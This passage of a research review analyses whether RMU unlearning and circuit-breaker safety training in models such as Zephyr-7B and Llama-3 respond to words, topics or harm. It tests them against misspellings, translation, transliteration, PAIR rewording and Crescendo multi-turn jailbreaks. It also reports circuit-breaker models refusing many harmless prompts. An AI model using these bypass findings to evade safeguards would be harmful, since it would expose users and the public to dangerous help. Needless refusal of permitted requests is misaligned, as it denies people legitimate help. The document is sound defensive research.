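Most of these tests left hazard words in the prompt, so the failure of rewording is weaker evidence for a topic trigger than it appears. The poems, the conversations and Jang and colleagues' jargon-free version changed only the question and kept the four answer options. As with the "SARS-CoV-2" questions, those options alone could set off the corruption. When letters replaced the technical terms, the definitions at the start still contained those terms.

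Doshi and Stickland's version with jargon replaced in both the question and the options is a better test. It was not the most effective change for Zephyr-7B on biology, so the model's accuracy on this version was at most 29.3%, its score with the most effective change. If the simpler wording preserved the question, an uncorrupted model should have scored close to the base model's 66.3%. Removing the jargon therefore probably didn't stop the corruption on most questions, although it may have had a partial effect, because the score also counts every badly formatted answer as wrong.

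This evidence also has two gaps. Doshi and Stickland replaced jargon only "wherever possible", and simple words such as "virus" and "infection" may be hazard words too, since they are common in papers on infectious disease. They also give no score for the base model on the reworded questions. Simplifying an expert question can remove the detail that distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones, and then even the base model would do badly. The base model's score is as necessary here as it is for misspelling, because a fall in that score could hide a recovery by RMU, whereas with misspelling it could make the recovery look more complete than it was.

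The misspelling and rewording results are evidence against a trigger made up of a few technical terms. They fit a trigger that covers much of the vocabulary of disease, including everyday words, or one that covers the subject as far as the early layers can recognise it. Either trigger would still work when plain English replaces jargon, but could fail when misspelling makes the words hard to recognise.

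Euphemisms and rare synonyms could help to show whether the trigger responds to words or topics. Łucki and colleagues, Doshi and Stickland, and Jang and colleagues do not report separate tests of them. A euphemism can raise the subject without any of its usual vocabulary, as when someone with a cold is "a bit under the weather", so only a topic trigger should respond to it. A rare synonym such as "catarrh" would show whether the trigger extends to related words that the forget texts seldom or never contain. Either test would need the base model's score for comparison, because a 7-billion-parameter model may well not have learned the rarer words.

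## The same questions in other languages

Translation changes a question's text more than misspelling or rewording does, but keeps its subject and any harmful purpose. A misspelled "virulence" still contains pieces of the original word, and a reworded question still uses everyday English. A Hindi translation shares almost no tokens with the English version because Hindi uses a different script.

Some tokens stay the same in translation. French and German spell "virulent" as English does, and names such as "SARS-CoV-2" often keep their Latin letters in Hindi or Korean text. A careful experimenter would remove these terms or compare questions with and without them.

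Once the shared terms are removed, an RMU model should score as well as the base model in that language if its trigger is English words, but stay close to chance if its trigger is a topic or harmful meaning.

### RMU on translated exam questions

Łucki and colleagues translated prompts into less common languages and found that this did not make the RMU version of Zephyr-7B significantly more responsive. They name no languages and give no scores. The result is only weak evidence that RMU responds to meaning, because Zephyr-7B may answer badly in those languages even without RMU.

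The table shows the scores, in per cent, that Jang and colleagues report for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on translated WMDP biology questions. They list two sets of results for Bengali and for Hindi.

| Language | Answered with a letter | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy by letter scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.9 | 38.7 | 30.2 |
| French | 29.7 | 42.4 | 29.7 |
| German | 31.5 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
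| Czech | 30.3 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Turkish | 31.2 | 37.0 | 28.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.1 | 36.9 | 29.9 |
| Korean | 31.0 | 33.8 | 28.3 |
| Arabic | 41.2 | 36.0 | 29.9 |
| Farsi | 41.0 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| Bengali | 42.3, 43.9 | 33.5, 30.4 | 28.4, 27.4 |
| Hindi | 50.6, 51.6 | 31.4, 34.1 | 28.0, 30.1 |

The scores in the last column are low in every language, as expected if the trigger is the topic. But Jang and colleagues give the base model's score only in English. They also say they translated the questions but don't mention the answer options, so the options may still have contained English hazard words.

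The share of questions answered with a letter varies much more. It is no higher than in English for the five translations in the Latin alphabet, and higher for Arabic, Farsi, Bengali and Hindi. We would expect this if shared words such as "virus" caused some of the corruption, though Korean doesn't fit the pattern.

Doshi and Stickland translated the options as well as the questions, and their results support the same conclusion. In Hindi, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered 91% of the WMDP biology questions with a letter. They also used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget biology in general, by training it on Wikipedia articles. Translating the test questions into Telugu raised the share that this model answered from about 25% to 96%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell to 31.2%, much as it had in Hindi.

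The model's answers were well formed again in Hindi and Telugu, which suggests that the corruption was weaker in those languages. The knowledge did not return, but Zephyr-7B may never have been able to use much of it in either language. If the base model gets only a third of the Hindi questions right, RMU has removed almost nothing there. French and German would test knowledge better, since Zephyr-7B probably handles them well, but they share many more hazard words with English.

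Doshi and Stickland's tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct offer a way around this problem. They trained one version of the model with RMU and another with LLMU, the method based on gradient ascent. The LLMU version scored 3.0% on the WMDP biology questions in English and 37.4% in Hindi, so Llama-3 can evidently read the Hindi questions and use some of its knowledge to answer them. The RMU version scored at most 21.3% on any altered form of the questions, including Hindi. If only English words triggered RMU, this version would have scored about as well in Hindi as the base model, presumably at least 37%.

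This is the best evidence that RMU's effect reaches beyond English words, but it comes from comparing two separately trained models, and the scores count badly formatted answers as wrong. When scored by answer letter, Jang and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B got 27.7% in English, German and Korean and 27.9% in Farsi. The identical scores may be a coincidence, but a model that gave nearly every question the same letter would also produce them. Jang and colleagues found similarly little change between languages with circuit breakers.

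RMU could also have damaged Llama-3's Hindi in general. The retain set, Wikitext, is in English, so the RMU loss does nothing to preserve activations on harmless Hindi text. Ruling this out would require testing the RMU model on harmless exam questions in Hindi, which neither group reports doing.

### Where different languages share activations

Whether a trigger learned in English works in Hindi depends on what the two languages have in common inside the model. Suppose that the activation for a question in language $\lambda$ is $s + p_\lambda$, where $s$ represents the meaning and $p_\lambda$ the features of that language. Suppose also that corruption starts when

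$$
w \cdot (s + p_\lambda) > \tau
$$

for some direction $w$ and threshold $\tau$. If $w$ responds mainly to $s$, the trigger works in every language the model understands. If it responds mainly to $p_{\text{English}}$, it works only in English. Training on English texts alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so much depends on how large $s$ is in the layers that RMU uses.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where $s$ is large. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same content in several languages and measured how similarly each layer arranges it, using linear centered kernel alignment:

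$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}
$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for the two languages, with one row per text and the average subtracted. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by rotation and scale. Another measure was how strongly activations cluster by language. On the two measures combined, layers 8 to 23 of the model's 32 were the most independent of language.

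They fine-tuned the model on history, law and high-school chemistry in all seven test languages, then applied RMU to one layer at a time. The forget set was chemistry and the retain set was history and law, both in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from their results for each language. The "new" languages are German, French, Hindi and Italian, which RMU training did not use.

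| Layer changed | Chemistry, trained languages | Chemistry, new languages | History and law, trained languages | History and law, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

At layer 2, RMU ruined the model's answers on nearly every subject in the new languages, including history and law, so the low chemistry scores there are not evidence of a topic trigger. At layers 9 and 16, RMU made the model fail at chemistry but mostly spared history and law. Hindi is the clearest case because its script differs from that of all three training languages. With RMU at layer 9, accuracy in Hindi fell from 64% to 0% on chemistry but only from 23% to 20% on history and law.

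This is good evidence that a model trained with RMU can learn a trigger that works across languages, at least when the training texts are in three of them. It doesn't prove that the trigger is the topic, because chemical formulas look the same in Hindi and English, and a model could tell chemistry from law by formulas and units alone. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model to connect translations of the same question. Since school chemistry is harmless, the experiment can't show whether RMU responds to harm.

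In Zephyr-7B, RMU trains layers 5 to 7, just below the range that Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu identified in Llama-3.1. The lower limit of that range depends on a tolerance that they set separately for each model, so it isn't a sharp boundary. The best layer also varied between models, from layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM-7b1 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Without the same measurements in Zephyr-7B, we can only say that its layers 5 to 7 may contain some shared meaning, probably less than later layers do.

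If Zephyr-7B resembles Llama-3.1, its RMU version might give results between those for layers 4 and 9. At layer 4, accuracy on history and law questions in Hindi fell from 23% to 6%, so general damage to the model's ability in other languages could realistically explain low scores on translated WMDP questions.

### Forgetting facts across languages

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* tests RMU in far more languages, with 174 combinations of language and script. Its forget sets contain facts about invented and real people and short stories rather than hazardous biology. For each of 27 languages, the researchers taught the facts to versions of three models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3), then made each version forget some of them in the same language. They measured the result as

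$$
\text{removal} = 100 \times \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{never}}}
$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer: before unlearning, after unlearning, and in a model that never learned the facts. Since $p_{\text{before}}$ comes from the same language as $p_{\text{after}}$, the measure includes the control that the translated WMDP results lack. GradDiff, in the table below, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

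| Method | Same language as in training | Question translated | Question and answer translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |

RMU's effect is almost fully preserved when the question is translated, but the middle column overstates how well the trigger works in a new language. To score an answer, the researchers supply its tokens one at a time and record the probability of each. When only the question is translated, the model still reads parts of the answer in the training language, and these could set off the corruption. The last column avoids this problem, and RMU removes much less there than the other methods do. It reached 90% removal in only 18% of the new languages. GradDiff's figure above 100 means that it made the answers less likely than they would be in a model that had never learned them, so it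 probably did broader damage.

The effect of unlearning can vary with script even within one language. Hindi can be written in its native script or in Latin letters. In one example, after unlearning with questions in Latin letters, the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in native script. This difference is hard to explain by meaning alone, because both versions of the question mean the same thing. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* presents this as a weakness of the methods it evaluates, rather than of RMU in particular.

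RMU carried over to new languages much better in the chemistry experiment. Facts about individual authors may require a narrower trigger, because the model must forget one author and remember another, so it can't rely on the subject. An author's name can also change spelling between scripts. The chemistry experiment also used three training languages. Its forget and retain sets covered different subjects, which is closer to RMU's usual training on WMDP.

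Studies of other unlearning methods generally find that forgetting transfers only partly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) concludes that the effects stay mostly within the training language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports frequent transfer between closely related languages in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, and weaker transfer across scripts. It also finds that forgetting can transfer from one language to another but not back. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that this can happen when languages share only some of their representations.

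Similar languages share words as well as representations, so these patterns fit both surface and topic triggers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also shows that a score without a control can mislead. After learning some facts in English, but before any unlearning, Gemma-2-9B scored 97 on questions about them in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian, 31 in Turkish and 12 in Chinese. Without that baseline, a score of 12 in Chinese after unlearning would have looked like successful forgetting.

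### Refusal training in 18 languages

Ordinary safety training has the same problem, since much of it uses English examples. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tests how well refusals carry over to other languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, none of which has RMU or circuit breakers. The benchmark pairs 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar length and structure in 18 languages, grouped by how much training data exists for each.

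When harmful requests were fully translated, Llama did not refuse about 8% of them in the language group with the most data and over 70% in the two groups with the least. Round-trip translation, which takes a request into another language, back into English and then into the other language again, often weakened refusal further. For Korean, it raised the share of requests that Aya did not refuse from 14% to 51%. This suggests that phrasing matters within a language, although the repeated translation may also have changed the meaning.

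In the mixed-language version, the harmful request is in English except for the few words that distinguish it from its harmless partner. Translating those words weakened refusal in all four groups of languages, including those with the most data, so models apparently rely heavily on those words.

Transliteration, which writes the translated request in a different alphabet, had the most uneven effect. Llama failed to refuse 99% of the requests in Korean written in Latin letters, and Aya failed to refuse 98%. For French written partly in Cyrillic, the rate was 0%. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should hardly change it. Yet Qwen's rate fell from 90% with ordinary translation to 0%, so something other than the alphabet must have differed.

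Ifebi and colleagues count every coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. A model that misunderstands a request in Yoruba and writes something irrelevant would therefore count as complying. The high rates show that the model often didn't refuse, but not that it gave harmful help.

To find out why, Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. The probes worked well from early layers onward in all but the group of languages with the least data. They also extracted a "refusal direction" $r$ from English requests and modelled refusal as a threshold:

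$$
r \cdot h > \tau
$$

where $h$ is the activation just after the request. In languages such as Swahili, the probes could still tell the requests apart, but the activations often didn't point far enough along $r$ to reach the threshold. In the languages with the least data, the difference between harmful and harmless requests itself became faint, and it lay along directions almost unrelated to those in English.

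Each probe learned from examples in its own language, so it may have relied on that language's words for dangerous things. Its success doesn't show that the model represents harm in the same way in every language. But the results do show that a model can contain information that doesn't trigger its response. The trigger that RMU learned from English papers might likewise not respond to virology in Hindi, even if a probe could recognise it at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. Measuring $\delta(t)$ on translated questions would test this directly.

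## What circuit breakers respond to

RMU trains on documents about a few subjects, such as papers on infectious disease, while circuit breakers train on short harmful replies in many categories, including cybercrime. This variety makes circuit breakers more likely to respond to harm, because harm is the one property all the replies share, whereas a topic trigger would have to cover many subjects. Circuit breakers can also use later layers, where the model probably represents more of a request's meaning, and this too makes a response to harm more likely.

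But the harmful replies also share features other than harm. An uncensored language model wrote them all, and they are short, whereas the harmless conversations come from other sources. Many of the harmful replies must also contain alarming words such as "steal" or "illegal". A trigger that responded to short, compliant answers full of such words might separate the two training sets about as well as one that responded to harm.

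Circuit breakers can trigger on the model's own reply as well as on the request, because the training covers both. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six attacks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a harmful request. When they added harmful text that gets past the model's refusals to the training data, such as a reply without its request, the attacks' average success rate fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The success rate is the share of requests that receive a harmful reply.

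Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind a harmful reply don't depend on the trick used to elicit it. If so, training only has to cover the kinds of harmful output, and the circuit breaker should trigger however a user words the request.

Attack success rates alone can't show whether the circuit breaker's trigger fired. An attack can fail because the model refuses, because corrupted activations turn its output into gibberish, or because it misinterprets the request. When an attack succeeds, either the trigger didn't fire or it fired and the reply was still usable.

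### Transfer between kinds of harm

If circuit breakers respond to harm in general, training them on one kind of harm should also make them work on others. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories, trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each, and attacked every version with requests from all six. Each version resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category, "Harmful and Illegal Activities", improved resistance in the other categories more than training on cybercrime did.

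The result lies between what we would expect if circuit breakers responded only to harm, in which case the training category would make no difference, and only to topic, in which case nothing would carry over to other categories. A broad category probably contains some examples that would also fit in the others, though, which could explain part of its advantage. The choice of category mattered less in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2.

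Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to models that read images and models that operate software tools. They added training examples for each, so their good results don't show that a trigger learned from text would carry over without those examples.

Circuit breakers could plausibly respond to harm in general. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that a model uses the same internal mechanism for different kinds of harmful reply. In one of its tests with translated requests, pruning, which removes selected weights, reduced harmful replies by more than 99% in three models. Circuit-breaker training could use the same mechanism, but it changes the model differently, so we can't assume that it does.

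### When the trigger fires

Zou and colleagues followed the activations token by token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. They gave each model the first line of a harmful reply, such as instructions for making an illegal drug, as if the model had already written it. At each token they compared the activations with and without circuit breakers:

$$
\cos\big(h_{\text{base}}(t),\, h_{\text{new}}(t)\big)
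$$

From layer 10 (the first of the two layers used in the loss) onward, the cosine fell sharply within the supplied line, so the circuit breaker triggered before the model wrote anything itself. But the line named the drug, so a hazard word, the subject and the harm all appeared together, and it is unclear which of them caused the response. The same is true of RMU's jump at "vir".

In another test with Mistral, Zou and colleagues broke up the drug's name to disguise it, and the trigger fired only after the model had begun to write. The trigger evidently doesn't need the intact name, although the name makes it fire earlier. A surface trigger that responded to many words could still explain this, because the model's continuation may have contained other hazard words.

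They also tested a set of harmful requests, supplying a compliant first line for each reply. The original Llama-3 then gave a harmful reply to 84.9% of the requests, compared with 3.3% for the circuit-breaker version. Corruption during the reply probably explains much of this difference, because the supplied line makes a polite refusal less likely.

The corrupted activations often became much longer too, although nothing in the loss requires this. Sondej and Yang point out that a model can reduce the cosine by adding a large random vector to the original activation. If the added vector $v$ is at right angles to the original activation $h$, then

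$$
\cos(h,\, h+v) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}}
$$

Adding a vector $v$ that is orthogonal to the original activation $h$ and three times as long lowers the cosine between $h$ and $h+v$ to about 0.32 without removing anything from $h$. Circuit breakers may therefore do much the same as RMU, adding noise on top of intact information. Sondej and Yang replaced the cosine with the dot product $h \cdot (h+v)$, which adding such a vector doesn't lower, because it equals $\lVert h \rVert^2$ however long $v$ is.

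### Comparison with a harmfulness probe

A developer can train a probe to recognise harmful replies from the model's activations and stop the model when it finds one, instead of corrupting the activations. Zou and colleagues trained two probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, on the same data as the circuit breakers. They set the probes' thresholds so that about as many harmless requests failed as with circuit breakers. The table gives the results in per cent. The last column averages five tests, including the unaltered requests.

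| Model and defence | Harmless requests refused | Success rate, unaltered requests | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none added | 2.0 | 57.8 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-7B, network probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 3.4 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, none added | 2.2 | 12.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
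| Llama-3-8B, network probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 6.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The probes work on a model without circuit breakers, so its activations must already contain most of the information needed to recognise these harmful replies. Circuit-breaker training may only have to link corruption to a distinction the model already makes. But the probes learned from the same two collections of text and could rely on the same accidental differences in style or vocabulary. Their success therefore doesn't show that the distinction is between harmful and harmless meaning.

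The probes read only the reply, while circuit breakers can also respond to the request. This may explain why circuit breakers did much better on unaltered requests, where the harm is obvious from the start. On manually written attacks against Mistral, where the request is often disguised, the network probe did slightly better: 5.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 6.8% against circuit breakers.

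### Misspelled and noisy text

Breaking up the drug name made the circuit breaker trigger later, but it still triggered. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that trying many random changes to spelling and capitalization eventually produced harmful replies from the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3.

This result says little about how the trigger handles a typical misspelling. If each altered request has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

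$$
1 - (1-p)^n
$$

If a model resists 999 out of 1,000 altered requests ($p = 0.001$), an attacker who makes $n = 3{,}000$ independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The success rate also doesn't show whether the circuit breaker failed to trigger or triggered but corrupted the model's representations too weakly to stop the reply.

### Rewording and euphemism

Zou and colleagues used two attacks, PAIR and TAP-Transfer, in which a language model rewrites harmful requests. PAIR adjusts the wording based on the target model's replies, while TAP-Transfer reuses rewrites developed against another model. These are the attacks' success rates in per cent, without and with circuit breakers.

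| Request | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |

Circuit breakers stopped most of the rewritten requests that had worked on the original models. But requests rewritten by PAIR succeeded about five times as often as unaltered ones with Mistral, and about six times as often with Llama-3. So the wording of a request matters, not only the harmfulness of the output. Rewriting methods like PAIR can also invent a story or an innocent reason for asking, so they may change the request's apparent purpose as well as its vocabulary. Zou and colleagues don't report how often the trigger failed to fire and how often it fired without stopping the reply.

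The evidence on euphemisms is anecdotal. A reader commenting on *breaking circuit breakers*, a 2024 blog post about the released Llama-3 version, reported that the model refuses a euphemistic question about killing one's boss. The question has no obvious hazard word, which is some evidence against the circuit breaker responding only to a list of words. However, the original Llama-3 may well refuse it too, so we don't know that the circuit breaker caused the refusal.

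Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that models often comply with harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. None of the ten models they list has circuit breakers. Circuit breakers might do better, because they can respond to a harmful answer even if the question about the past looked harmless.

### Translated requests

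Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages with Google Translate, then translated the replies back into English for scoring. The reductions below are calculated from their percentage success rates.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Reduction | Llama-3-8B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7 → 7.4 | 85% | 24.8 → 3.3 | 87% |
| Italian | 50.7 → 6.6 | 87% | 26.6 → 3.7 | 86% |
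| Ukrainian | 50.7 → 9.1 | 82% | 21.1 → 3.3 | 84% |
| Thai | 31.2 → 12.8 | 59% | 22.4 → 2.9 | 87% |
| Zulu | 6.6 → 3.7 | 44% | 4.6 → 2.9 | 37% |
| Guarani | 14.5 → 4.1 | 72% | 16.2 → 5.0 | 69% |

Circuit breakers reduce harmful replies to requests in Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian nearly as much as they do for unaltered English requests, where the reduction is about 90%. The original models often gave harmful replies in these languages, so the low rates with circuit breakers can't come from a failure to understand the requests. The Zulu results are much less informative, because even the original models rarely gave a harmful reply.

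A trigger that responded only to English words in the request should have failed on Mandarin. But Mistral or Llama-3 may have answered some of the translated requests in English, and English words in the reply could have set off the corruption. Scoring the replies written in the language of the request separately would help. As with RMU, general damage to the models' other languages could also explain some of the reduction.

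Not all defences transfer this well across languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared attacks and defences in ten languages and found that protection depended on both the language and the model.

### Harmful requests spread over several turns

Zou and colleagues focused on single requests. Protection is much weaker when a harmful request emerges gradually over a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports human tests of Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other defences. The testers obtained harmful replies in 169 of 240 cases before the circuit breaker fired, and in another 17 only after it had fired. The attacks therefore usually succeeded because the circuit breaker failed to fire.

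In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers using Crescendo, a method that approaches a harmful request through a series of seemingly harmless questions. In automated conversations, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

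The effect of circuit breakers varied with the subject. They lowered the attack success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making an incendiary weapon, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email. For instructions on altering a firearm, the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With at most 20 attempts per subject, most of these differences could be due to chance. Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that one of their firearm results looks unusual because the training data lacked similar examples. That would be consistent with circuit breakers responding partly to topic.

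They then examined five successful conversations, which they had carried out by hand. They kept the final harmful reply word for word and changed only the text before it. To classify each token of the reply, they trained a probe on layer 20 activations from the circuit-breaker training data. The probe distinguished tokens in the harmful set from tokens in the retain set with 99.9% accuracy.

The probe classified far more of the reply's tokens as harmful when the reply followed a direct request for the harmful material than when it followed the full conversation. After the full conversation, the activations were closer to those for harmless training texts. A single earlier question and answer usually caused a sharp drop in the share of tokens classified as harmful.

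This result is evidence against the claim that the activations behind a harmful reply are the same however a user obtains it. It is also hard to explain with a simple trigger based on surface wording or topic, because the reply had the same wording and topic each time. Its information was also equally harmful. The trigger may respond to whether the whole exchange looks like a harmful request and its answer.

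The model may instead have learned to treat longer exchanges as harmless, because the harmful training examples contain only a short request and reply, or the reply alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message and got nearly the same result, so the markers that separate the speakers aren't responsible, but the length could be. Placing an equally long but unrelated conversation before the direct request would test this. If the probe also classified that reply as harmless, the effect would come from length rather than from a seemingly innocent purpose.

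Bullwinkel and colleagues also prevented the model from using its earlier replies when it processed its last reply. In some conversations, such as one about an illegal drug, this raised the share of tokens classified as harmful. In others it made little difference, and the researchers suspect the user's questions mattered more there.

They acknowledge that their probe may detect some difference between the conversations and its training data other than harmfulness. The probe also doesn't measure corruption directly. Comparing the base model's activations with the circuit-breaker model's at each token of the final reply would show whether the trigger had fired.

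When given the five requests directly, the circuit-breaker model politely refused four and answered the fifth with gibberish. Only the gibberish clearly shows the circuit breaker's effect, since ordinary safety training could explain the refusals.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports a similar difference in commercial models, where translating a harmful request no longer works well by itself but spreading it over several turns often does.

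More varied training data can fix part of the problem. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained circuit breakers with harmful requests and replies from multi-turn conversations. Crescendo's success rate fell from 34% to 10% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 62% to 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 40% to 12% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. A model can therefore learn to recognise harmful replies at the end of a conversation. But the retrained models also refused many harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from circuit breakers that activate too readily.

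### Harmless requests that look harmful

Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3. They tested 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and counted gibberish responses as refusals along with polite ones.

Most WildChat requests probably don't look dangerous. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) created *OR-Bench* to measure unnecessary refusals. It is a harder test because its harmless prompts resemble harmful requests. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the refusal rate on part of this benchmark rose from 4% with the original Llama-3 to 38.5% with circuit breakers.

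In the comments on *breaking circuit breakers*, one of the post's writers suggested that the model had come to react more to words such as "illegal" than to the request as a whole. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter agreed that this happens but thought it couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused the euphemistic question about the boss and harmful requests in French.

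Some prompts that these benchmarks treat as harmless are harmful. *DDOR* (2026) identifies a question about disguising illegal income in OR-Bench's set of 1,000 hard prompts and criticises the benchmark for relying on one model's replies to decide what is harmless. But a few such mistakes wouldn't explain a rise of 34.5 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues found the same problem in three models and on four benchmarks. They argue that harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how methamphetamine harms the body, have activations close to those for harmful requests. Their own method, X-Boundary, adds such questions and helpful answers to the retain set. It also adds a loss term,

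$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{refusal}}),\, h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{safe}}))\big)
$$

where $x_{\text{refusal}}$ is a harmful request with a refusal and $x_{\text{safe}}$ is a harmless question that looks harmful, with its answer. The new term pushes the activations for refusals away from those for the harmless answers. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused and Crescendo's success rate, all in per cent. Both kinds of training used multi-turn examples.

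| Model | Training | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none added | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | circuit breakers | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Boundary | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none added | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | circuit breakers | 20.6 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 | 12.0 |
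| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Boundary | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | none added | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B | circuit breakers | 45.2 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | X-Boundary | 19.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

Ordinary circuit-breaker training made all three models refuse many more harmless prompts. As with RMU, the change barely showed on MMLU, the main test of general knowledge, where Llama-3's score fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%.

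X-Boundary kept most of the protection of ordinary circuit-breaker training while refusing far fewer harmless prompts. So the models can distinguish many harmful requests from harmless questions that resemble them, but ordinary circuit-breaker training doesn't fully use this ability. Better-matched training data made the circuit breaker respond more specifically to harmful meaning, although the extra loss term may also have contributed.

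A refusal doesn't prove that a circuit breaker fired, because ordinary safety training can produce the same words. But Lu and colleagues argue that circuit-breaker training moves activations for harmful text toward those for refusals, which the retain set preserves. If so, the changed activations could also cause a polite refusal. Finding out would require comparing the activations for these harmless prompts with the base model's.

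The refusals in the retain set also affect how broadly the trigger responds. When Zou and colleagues left them out of Llama-3's training, the average attack success rate fell further, from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's general abilities declined.

### Comparison with RMU

Misspelling words in a question appears to restore many of the correct answers a model loses after RMU. In the one published activation test of a disguised word, the circuit breaker still fired, but later. However, the RMU tests used multiple-choice questions, which a model answers with a single letter, so if RMU doesn't respond to a misspelled word in the question, there is no long reply in which it could respond to the subject. A circuit breaker that doesn't fire on the request can still fire on the reply. Testing RMU with written answers would make this comparison fairer.

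RMU is also scored by the share of correct answers, while circuit breakers are scored by the share of harmful replies. Both scores fall when a model misunderstands a translated question, so translation can make either method look more effective than it is.

When questions were reworded, the accuracy of RMU models mostly stayed close to chance, while PAIR got harmful replies from circuit-breaker models more often than unaltered requests did. These results don't show that RMU's trigger recognises meaning better than circuit breakers do, because PAIR searched for wording that worked, while the RMU tests used fixed kinds of rewording and often left hazard words in the answer options.

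No test of RMU closely matches the Crescendo tests. The nearest is Łucki and colleagues' use of optimisation to find text that raises accuracy when placed before the questions. In both cases, earlier text weakened the protection although the hazardous material stayed the same, but Crescendo uses ordinary conversation rather than optimised text.

Both methods also affect harmless text that contains hazard words. The effect was measured as a drop in accuracy for RMU and a rise in refusals for circuit breakers, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared.

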